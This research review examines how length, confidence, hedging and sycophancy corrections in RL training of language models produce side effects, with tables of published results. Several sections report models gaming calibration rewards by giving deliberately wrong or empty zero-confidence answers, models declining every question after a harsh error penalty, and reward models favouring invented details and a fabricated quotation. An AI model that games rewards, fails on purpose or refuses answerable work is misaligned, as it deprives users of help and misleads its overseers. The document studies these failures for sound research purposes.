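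### The GRPO experiment

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, four in this case, and the reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

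The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. The penalised reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (tokens in y) / 100

with λ at 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, cutting 25 tokens from an answer gains it 2 points. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies at each setting, each with a different random seed, for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback.

They then gave the policies several tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, which the model answers with a single letter. TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions without options, and the model replies with its best guess and its estimate of the probability that the guess is right. To test for sycophancy, the researchers pushed back on the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

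| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

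Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a correct guess comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence was no better than chance at telling them apart.

Training without a penalty left TriviaQA accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The changes in all four TriviaQA measures were statistically significant at λ = 8 but borderline at best at λ = 4. Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the original rate was already too high to rise much, although 65% leaves some room for an increase.

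The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. At λ = 8 the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% at λ = 0. A test of 1,000 questions would normally be accurate to within about 3 points, so most of the width of the λ = 8 interval must come from differences between the four runs, some of which probably lost far more accuracy than others.

Most of the growth in overconfidence also comes from falling accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the extra 19 points, and rising confidence accounts for the other 4.

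The stronger penalty probably overcorrected for length too. Training lengthened answers by 12 tokens without a penalty and shortened them by 22 tokens with λ at 8. A straight line between these two results suggests that a λ of about 3 would have kept the length constant, so 8 was more than twice what was needed. This estimate is rough, partly because a 256-token limit during training may have restricted how much answers grew without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues define overcorrection more narrowly and classify the result as substitution only.

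### Why confidence might rise

The proposed mechanism is that hedges add tokens without raising the reward model's score. At λ = 8, deleting a 15-token caveat gains 1.2 points, as does deleting 15 tokens of useful detail. But the reward model will probably lower the score for the missing detail, and it may even raise it for the missing caveat, since reward models tend to penalise hedging. Training should therefore remove caveats first. Lamparth and colleagues also cite evidence that models write more when they are uncertain. If so, a length penalty most affects the answers where doubt is most appropriate.

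The experiment didn't test these steps. The researchers didn't report how many hedges the policies used, or measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty. They suggest checking this by comparing answers of the same length to the same prompt. The confidence measure is also indirect. Writing "0.84" takes about as many tokens as writing "0.80", so the penalty doesn't directly favour the higher number. For the penalty to raise stated confidence, a tendency to drop caveats would have to carry over to numerical estimates. All the results come from one starting model, one reward model and one training dataset.

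A policy could exploit other weaknesses in this reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), who rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 features that a language-model judge disliked, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover confidence. A policy that learned to invent details might also become less accurate, even if its hedging did not change.

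### Could shorter answers alone explain the lost accuracy?

A length penalty could lower accuracy by removing a sentence or two of reasoning that may help a model answer correctly. On TriviaQA the model is asked for only a guess and a probability, which leaves little to shorten, but Lamparth and colleagues do not report the length of the replies. If the original model often added some reasoning anyway, the penalised policies may have lost accuracy by leaving it out. Steady accuracy on MMLU counts against another explanation, a general loss of knowledge.

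More frequent refusals could also lower accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals, but they consider an increase unlikely, partly because the grader compared each guess with the correct answer. An increase is still possible, since such a grader would mark a refusal wrong. Reading the replies from the worst run would help settle both questions.

### Excessive caution after PPO

In another experiment, models trained with a length penalty were still too cautious, which is almost the opposite of overconfident. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models using PPO, with and without a length penalty. They used a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and had GPT-4 compare each policy with the model before reinforcement learning. Without the penalty, the win rate fell sharply late in training.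 The penalty made training steadier, but the win rate still declined towards the end, which Miao and colleagues attribute to habits that a length penalty doesn't address, such as excessive caution.

The length penalty helped overall. The researchers also compared both policies with one trained using their own method, which penalises a change in the activity of the policy's final layer. With Llama-3-8B on general instructions, their method beat plain PPO by 68% to 12%, with the rest ties, but it beat penalised PPO by only 58% to 16%. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, it beat plain PPO by 78% to 10% and penalised PPO by 52% to 18%.

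The opposite side effects could have a common cause. A refusal is short, so it avoids most of the penalty, and Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on harmlessness labels favoured short answers. A language model can easily score well with that kind of reward model by refusing, or with one that gives hedging low scores by sounding certain. However, Miao and colleagues illustrate the excessive caution with examples and don't measure whether the penalty made it more common. The caution may have been present before the correction and remained afterwards, so this is weaker evidence of substitution than the GRPO experiment.

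### When reasoning becomes too short

Developers also penalise length in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The aim is usually to save computation, and the main reward often comes from checking the final answer, so there may be no reward-model bias to correct. Too strong a penalty can make the model leave out working it needs. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that penalties applied throughout training can make the reasoning collapse.

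*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) traces such losses to the way developers combine the penalty with the reward for correctness. In a common formula, a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores

1 − γ · (length in tokens)

If γ is 0.0005, a correct 400-token solution to an easy problem scores 0.8, while a correct 1,600-token solution to a hard one scores 0.2, little more than a wrong answer. The penalty is therefore largest on the problems that need the most working. The paper also identifies a diluted length baseline as a cause of trouble. Wrong answers receive no penalty under this formula, so the group's average penalty is lower than the penalty on a correct answer of ordinary length.

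A gentler formula did less harm in *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a forum post about experiments by Luc Feron and a collaborator. They trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems with the reward

accuracy × (1 − α · σ(z))

where accuracy is 1 or 0, σ is the logistic function, and z is how many standard deviations the answer is longer than the average correct answer to the same problem. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length scores 0.8, and even a very long one scores at least 0.6. The model kept its accuracy on a recent maths competition, though the researchers tested it with only one attempt per problem.

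After maths training with a length penalty, the model took more shortcuts on other tasks. Before training, it counted the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text correctly 94% of the time by checking every word. Afterwards it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. With 100 attempts each, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 45 comparisons. The comparison was with the model before any reinforcement learning, so maths training without a penalty might have had some of the same effect. Asking the model to work step by step brought back the word-by-word check, which suggests it had kept the ability. It refused fraud-related requests more tersely, but its overall refusal rate barely changed. Hallucinations in ordinary chats did not increase.

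*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a similar shortcut in a model that generates search queries. The model's reasoning may be short because the user's intent is obvious, or because the model has guessed a popular query without using the input, and a uniform length penalty favours both. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its queries relevant without it.

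Shorter reasoning can also be more accurate. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), a length penalty cut output from 115 tokens to 17 on a task with two possible answers, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares penalties of different strengths across three models and two kinds of task. As outputs grew longer, the accuracy of a single answer rose and then fell. The most common answer among many attempts kept improving, but individual attempts varied more. The best penalty differed between models and methods, so a strength that works for one model may be too high for another.

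Reasoning can collapse without a length penalty too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank to almost nothing under ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome. The proposed method rewards useful reasoning steps and penalises length. Without the length penalty, its responses grew without limit. According to *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026), training with a short context limit may also shorten outputs by itself. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers therefore need a run with the same settings and no penalty, like the λ = 0 runs in the GRPO experiment.

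Some newer methods vary the penalty:

- *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the share of attempts that solved the problem. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that answer pays an eighth of the full penalty.
- *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) adjusts the penalty as the model's performance changes. This cut length by more than half on maths problems with comparable accuracy, and avoided the collapse seen with fixed penalties.
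- *LEASH* (2026) raises the penalty when outputs exceed a target length and lowers it when they fall short. It cut reasoning length by 60% while performance remained competitive.

A length penalty may also have the welcome side effect of making a model's written reasoning more likely to disclose what influenced its answer. Feron and a collaborator gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. When penalised models switched to the hinted answer, they cited the hint as the reason more often than the original model did. To test whether shorter answers explained the increase, the researchers took the rate at which the original model cited the hint at each answer length, then averaged those rates using the penalised model's mix of lengths. At the strongest penalty, about 59% of the increase remained unexplained. The same calculation on the TriviaQA replies would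 show how much of the lost accuracy a change in length could explain.

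## Does correcting overconfidence produce needless hedging?

Correcting overconfidence can produce needless hedging, mainly when the correction is too strong or ignores whether the answer is right. In one experiment, a high penalty for wrong answers made a small model reply "I don't know" even to problems it had always solved. Milder corrections have mostly left models overconfident. The evidence is more limited than for length corrections. It comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters and covers stated confidence and refusals to answer more than caveats in ordinary conversation.

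### Tying confidence to quality

Leng and colleagues designed two corrections for the reward models' preference for high stated confidence. Both try to reward confidence in good responses and doubt in bad ones, rather than lowering the reward for confidence for all responses.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. The researchers take a preference pair and make two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

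−log σ(r(w, high) − r(w, low)) − log σ(r(l, low) − r(l, high))

High confidence wins in half of the comparisons and low confidence in the other half, so the data are balanced. But a rejected answer can still be correct. If it lost because it was rude, for example, the reward model learns to favour doubt about a correct answer. Leng and colleagues reduced this risk by using only pairs with a clear gap in quality scores.

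The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 1 point above average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores 1 point below average, the same confidence costs 0.8.

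This formula could cause needless hedging, because a correct answer can easily score below average when most answers are good. The adjustment is also linear in s, so it favours extremes. The best value of s is always 0 or 1, even for a model only slightly more likely than not to beat the average.

The table shows calibration errors for Llama3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

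| Test | Accuracy, plain PPO | Error, plain PPO | Error, PPO-M | Error, PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 91% | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Professional knowledge | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Object counting | 49% | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K | 11% | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Accuracy changed by less than 3 points on every test. Calibration error has no sign, so it usually can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. But on GSM8K the model was right only about 11% of the time, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.12 of the error. Nearly all of the remaining 0.80 or more must be overconfidence, which means both methods undercorrected on that test.

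The corrections didn't reliably improve the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On SciQ, discrimination fell from 0.65 with plain PPO to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C. The lower calibration error there must therefore come from a general drop in confidence. That helps a model that is too confident everywhere, but it can make the model underconfident on easy questions.

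Correcting overconfidence may have produced needless hedging when Leng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the PPO-M loss added to DPO. Compared with plain DPO on the same data, the correction lowered calibration error on five of the six tests. On SciQ, the easiest, it raised the error from 0.015 to 0.097, while accuracy stayed at about 89%. The simplest explanation is that confidence fell below accuracy, though the published error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

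### Removing the penalty on hedges

Fein and colleagues studied verbal hedging by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Hedging the correct answer made the reward models choose it over a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The researchers then removed the hedging direction from each reward model's activations, using the same projection as for verbosity.

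| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge, before | Accuracy lost to the hedge, after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The negative figures for two of the five models mean that the effect reversed, with a correct answer now beating a wrong one slightly more often with the hedge than without it.

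A reward model can have a penalty near zero without being well calibrated. A well-calibrated one would favour directness in correct answers and hedging in wrong ones, so both percentages in the next table should be close to 100. The figures are for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and the comparisons of correct answers include only questions on which the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

| Questions | Direct beats hedged, correct answers | Hedged beats direct, wrong answers |
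|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC | 100% → 73.6% | 3.3% → 65.8% |
| MMLU | 99.8% → 69.6% | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| PlausibleQA | 95.0% → 72.0% | 23.9% → 59.7% |
| BigBench | 91.4% → 55.5% | 16.8% → 60.6% |

The correction made the reward model much better at scoring hedges on wrong answers but worse at scoring them on correct answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the policy is right. On GSM8K-MC, the share of answers for which the reward favours a hedge rose by 26.4 points among correct answers and 62.5 points among wrong ones. If a policy is right 90% of the time, the reward favours about 24 more needless hedges per 100 answers and only 6 more useful ones. The two increases are equal when the policy is right about 70% of the time. But a confident error usually does more harm than an unnecessary caveat, so the correction could still be worthwhile for a more accurate policy.

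These percentages show how often each version scores higher, not by how much. If the hedged and direct versions now score almost the same, training on the reward would barely encourage hedging. Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy on the corrected rewards, so the effect on hedging is untested.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the correction. When the original and corrected reward models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as expressing significantly more uncertainty. The correction therefore affects ordinary text as well as the stock phrase used to build it, but the ratings don't show whether the extra uncertainty was justified.

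### Changing the strength of the correction

Fein and colleagues' experiment on stated confidence shows most clearly how the effect depends on correction strength. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first. They then attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to that answer and recorded which version scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should score the high-confidence version highest on questions it gets right and a lower-confidence version highest on the others. The table gives the rank correlation between ranking the correct answer first and the confidence level of the top-scoring version, at each correction strength.

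| Reward model | No correction | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The two Skywork-Qwen models did best at a strength of 1.0, and the two Llama-based models at 0.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, though, the gain at 0.5 was smaller than the margin of error, so leaving it uncorrected would have worked about as well. DeBERTa's preferences were almost unrelated to correctness at any strength.

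Full removal, at a strength of 1.0, reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation by almost two thirds, so the chosen directions must have carried useful information about correctness as well as bias. At 1.5, the projection subtracts more than the whole component, so a component of 2 along one of the directions becomes 2 − 1.5 × 2 = −1, which has the opposite sign and half the original size. In all four newer models, this strength removed most or all of the correlation.

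A reward model would have a correlation near zero whether it always favoured high confidence or always favoured low confidence, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean too much hedging. The sweep shows that too strong a correction destroys calibration, but not whether it leaves the model favouring hedging or overconfidence. The sweep also covered only three strengths, so the best setting for each model could lie between them.

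### When is it right not to answer?

To call a hedge or a refusal needless, one needs a rule for when it is justified. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, describe a rule they credit to Kalai and colleagues. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

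p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds t and decline otherwise.

If the penalty for an error is 3, the confidence threshold t is 0.75. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. If the penalty is 9, t rises to 0.9 and the same answer scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the model should decline to answer.

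Whether that silence is an overcorrection depends on how much an error would actually harm the user. A penalty of 9 may be too low for a question about a drug dose, but in a pub quiz it makes the model withhold answers that people would want. Benchmark makers also decide how much errors count. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, bases 10% of its overall index on accuracy on its AA-Omniscience test and 5% on non-hallucination on the same test.

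### Rewards that pay for giving up

A calibration reward can favor wrong answers even when its penalty for errors seems reasonable. Suppose a model gives an answer with confidence c and loses (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. This is the Brier score. For a given answer, the model minimizes its expected loss by stating its true probability of being right. With an 80% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.8, it loses 0.16 on average. But it can avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

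*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that when calibration was the only reward for the whole response, the model quickly learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. The paper's method fixes this by adding 1 point for a correct answer.

With the extra point, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². This is never negative and grows as the model becomes more likely to be right, so the model never gains by giving up. Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the highest expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better by failing those questions on purpose. Tan and colleagues calculate that a similar reward based on logarithms makes giving up worthwhile when p is below about 0.65.

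They tested these rewards on several small models. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on questions about a set of source texts. The researchers had removed two of the texts at random, so the remaining texts lacked the facts needed to answer some questions. A language model judged whether each response declined to answer, and responses that declined count as wrong.

| Reward | Easy, declined | Easy, correct | Hard, declined | Hard, correct |
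|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8% | 53.9% | 26.6% | 11.4% |
| Correctness only | 0.2% | 66.6% | 6.0% | 21.3% |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.8% | 66.4% | 25.1% | 18.9% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 3.3% | 64.9% | 52.6% | 13.8% |
| Correctness + log | 6.8% | 62.8% | 66.4% | 10.5% |
| Brier only | 92.8% | 2.5% | 95.5% | 0.1% |

The single-weight Brier reward kept refusals near their level before training and reduced accuracy only slightly. The double-weight version produced more refusals, but most of the extra ones on hard questions were justified. Compared with training on correctness only, the model declined 46.6 more questions per 100 and got 7.5 fewer right. If all the lost accuracy came from refusals, only about one extra refusal in six replaced a correct answer. Under the logarithmic reward, the same calculation gives a share of more than half on easy questions. A developer who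 accepts answers with an even chance of being right would call many of those refusals needless.

How much harm a reward does depends on the model. On difficult maths problems, both the double-weight Brier reward and the logarithmic reward reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to almost zero. Qwen3-4B declined fewer than 1% of the same problems under either reward and got 69% and 79% right. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 42% when trained on correctness alone, so under these rewards it did better to decline many of the problems.

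### Too modest on easy questions

Training that doesn't reward giving up can still leave a model underconfident on some questions. Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on a large set of maths problems, which they sorted by how often another model had solved them. The confidence figures below combine their accuracy and calibration results.

| Reward | Easy, correct | Easy, stated confidence | Hard, correct | Hard, stated confidence |
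|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% | 99% | 32% | 99% |
| Correctness + Brier | 95% | 86% | 31% | 50% |
| Correctness + log | 94% | 77% | 27% | 33% |

Across all problems, the Brier-trained model's average confidence was within 3 points of its accuracy. But it was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones. A developer who checked only the overall average would miss both errors. The logarithmic reward nearly removed the overconfidence on hard problems, but the model trained with it stated 77% confidence in answers to easy problems that were right 94% of the time.

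Even a perfect scoring rule might not prevent needless hedging. If a model can't fully distinguish easy problems from hard ones, its best confidence estimate for each problem lies between its accuracy on the two groups. Lowering its confidence overall then makes its estimates more accurate on hard problems but less accurate on easy ones. To avoid this, the model has to get better at telling the two apart, which a stronger penalty doesn't guarantee.

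### How one penalty can silence every answer

The most extreme result comes from an experiment with the simple reward for answering or declining. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer received a fixed penalty. Before training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and declining would earn the same average reward at a penalty of 2.34.

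| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.87 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

At a penalty of 2.93, the model started below the required accuracy but passed 75% within 40 training steps, so it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.36, its accuracy reached only 77 to 80% before it almost entirely stopped answering.

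With a penalty of 9.36, an answer is worth giving only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right, so declining many of those problems was correct. But in both runs, the model also declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Its answers to these would almost certainly have been right, so declining them was needless by the reward's own standard.

The way GRPO compares answers within a group may explain this. A problem affects the model's tendency to answer only if some of the sampled responses answer and others decline. Bottman and Oblomkov show that this effect is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the share of responses that answer. A problem that the model always answers has an h of 1, so it has no effect. Harder problems, where the model sometimes declines, make it more likely to decline, and this can spread to the easy ones. Once the model declines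 every problem, h is zero, and training has no answers left to reinforce.

A model can also get stuck answering every question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that if every sampled response is an answer, changing the paper's penalty setting for errors shifts all the rewards equally, so subtracting the group average cancels the change. The paper's reinforcement-learning results were inconclusive and varied between runs. Rewarding refusals can also limit what a model learns, because a model that has learned to decline difficult questions may stop attempting them, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes.

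Training a model to decline doesn't have to produce this collapse. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for answering answerable questions correctly, and for declining unanswerable ones and explaining what is missing. The final model answered more of the answerable questions correctly than a version trained only on sample responses, with a small increase in false refusals. Refusing everything would lower the reward because the training also rewards correct answers.

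The timing of the penalty may also matter. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic puzzles where it could either make an unproved claim for a small guaranteed reward or attempt a proof that might fail. Attempting a proof is like answering a maths problem, and making the unproved claim is like declining to answer. They started with a large reward for successful proofs, then reduced it once the model had become better at them. In three runs, the model still attempted a proof at least 67% of the time. When training used the smaller reward from the start, that share fell to between 4 and 15% and was at most 47% by the end. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a low penalty for errors and raise it only after the model's accuracy has passed the new threshold, but they did not test this.

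## Does correcting sycophancy produce contrarian models?

Correcting sycophancy can make a model stubborn, so that it rejects good corrections along with bad ones. There is almost no evidence that it makes a model contrarian in the strict sense of disagreeing with a claim because the user believes it. Most of the training experiments use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much of the other evidence comes from changing a model's prompt or activations rather than the reward or preference data.

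### Three different failures

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion; the model shifts towards it; and the shift makes the answer worse by the standards of sound reasoning. Agreeing with a user who is right meets at most the first two, so it isn't sycophancy.

A model can handle disagreement badly in three ways:

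- It can yield to unsupported pressure, dropping a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason.
- It can refuse a correct correction, keeping a wrong answer when the user supplies good evidence against it.
- It can disagree for its own sake, becoming less inclined to accept a claim because the user has made it.

Only the last of these is contrarian. Most studies measure the first two. A model that ignores its users would score perfectly on the first and very poorly on the second.

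### How far should the user move the model?

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, take their target from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If X is a claim and E is a piece of evidence, the new probability of X should be

P(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a tax exemption applying to the user. The user then mentions a letter from the tax office. The model estimates that people get such a letter in 60% of cases where the exemption applies and 20% of cases where it doesn't. The new probability should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.12), or 67%. A model that goes to 90% has moved too far, and one that goes to 45% has moved too little. A contrarian model would drop below 40%. If the user had only asked "Are you sure?", and was equally likely to ask this whether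 or not the exemption applied, the probability should have stayed at 40%.

BASIL takes every number on the right-hand side of the equation from the model itself. It therefore tests whether the model's beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether they are true, so it can be used for moral questions and others without agreed answers. To isolate sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues compare three prompts. One gives only the evidence, another adds that a named third party believes X, and the last adds that the user believes X. The difference between the user's effect and the third party's is the part specific to the user. In GPT-4o-mini this difference was small. The user's belief raised the log odds of X by 0.40 on average, and a third party's belief raised them by 0.32.

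However, BASIL measures error against the value calculated from E and gives no weight to anyone's opinion. That is reasonable if the user knows nothing about the subject, but it would count some deference to a tax accountant as a mistake.

Atwell and colleagues also found that when a model updated too little on the evidence, sycophancy tended to reduce its error, because the user's opinion happened to push its estimate in the right direction. Removing sycophancy from such a model could make its estimates worse unless something else made it update more.

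### What happens inside reward models

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy in the same five reward models they had tested for length and hedging. They added a user's suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and recorded how often the reward model preferred it. The table covers only questions that each reward model got right without a suggestion, so the ideal figures are 0% when the suggested answer is wrong and 100% when it is correct.

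| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The last column shows the closest thing to contrarian behaviour in these results. Skywork-Llama-8B had originally picked the correct answer to all of these questions, but it switched away from about 11% of those answers when the user suggested them. A penalty on agreement could cause this, but so could chance, because some of the original choices must have been narrow and any change to the prompt would overturn a few. Replacing the suggestion with an irrelevant sentence would show how many. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the same model picked it 31% of the time, so it doesn't generally avoid what the user proposes.

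Fein and colleagues then applied the projection that had worked for verbosity and hedging to sycophancy, removing the direction that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. The next table shows their results, averaged over four sets of questions. The last two columns cover questions that the reward model gets wrong by itself, where a correct suggestion is most useful.

| Reward model | Sided with wrong user, before | After | Accepted help from right user, before | After |
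|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement in all five models. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, helpful agreement fell 54 points and harmful agreement fell 2. On GSM8K-MC, the correction raised the rate at which this model sided with wrong users from 76% to 89%. Since the two measures cover different questions, a reward model that is nearly always right could still benefit overall from the correction if its users are often wrong.

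A further test suggests why the projection failed. Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on reward models' activations to distinguish agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with a user who is right. Given one example of each, the classifiers told them apart 49 to 77% of the time, depending on the reward model, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear correction therefore has little information it can use to reduce agreement with users who are wrong while preserving agreement with users who are right.

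An earlier method tried to solve this problem through the choice of training examples. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's activations to produce a sycophancy score S, then changed the reward to

r(x, y) − λ · S(x, y)

When they trained the probe only on questions of opinion, it gave a positive score to any agreement, which would have penalised a model for agreeing that the Earth is round. They added examples in which the user states whether a film review is positive or negative, and labelled an answer sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong. They also set λ separately for each reward model, because reward models have different scales. Among answers to the same prompt, the penalty typically varies three quarters as much as the original reward.

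Their main test asked a language model, OpenChat-3.5, for feedback on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem, claimed to dislike it, or gave no opinion. The researchers measured how often the feedback was more positive with each stated opinion than with none, then subtracted the rate for "dislike" from the rate for "like". A positive gap indicates sycophancy, and a negative one would indicate a contrarian model. Best-of-N sampling with the original reward model, UltraRM, widened the gap as N rose to 32, while the penalised reward narrowed it. With another reward model, Starling-RM, best-of-N sampling narrowed the gap even without the penalty, so not every reward model makes this kind of sycophancy worse.

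Papadatos and Freedman reported no loss of quality but didn't measure it. Poems have no correct answer, so the test also can't show whether the probe avoids penalizing agreement with users who are right. In the probe's training examples about poems, the sycophantic response shares the user's view and the other response is neutral. A policy could do well under a penalty based on this probe by giving every poem the same lukewarm comments, including good poems that the user rightly likes.

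### Training a policy to stand firm

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested directly for overcorrection in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 cases where a model had answered wrongly, added "I think the answer is [correct answer], I am not sure" to the question, and counted how often the model accepted the correction. The table shows this rate alongside accuracy on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer.

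| Method | Mistral-7B, accuracy despite user's error | Mistral-7B, accepted correction | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy despite user's error | Qwen2.5-7B, accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Training on anti-sycophancy examples | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

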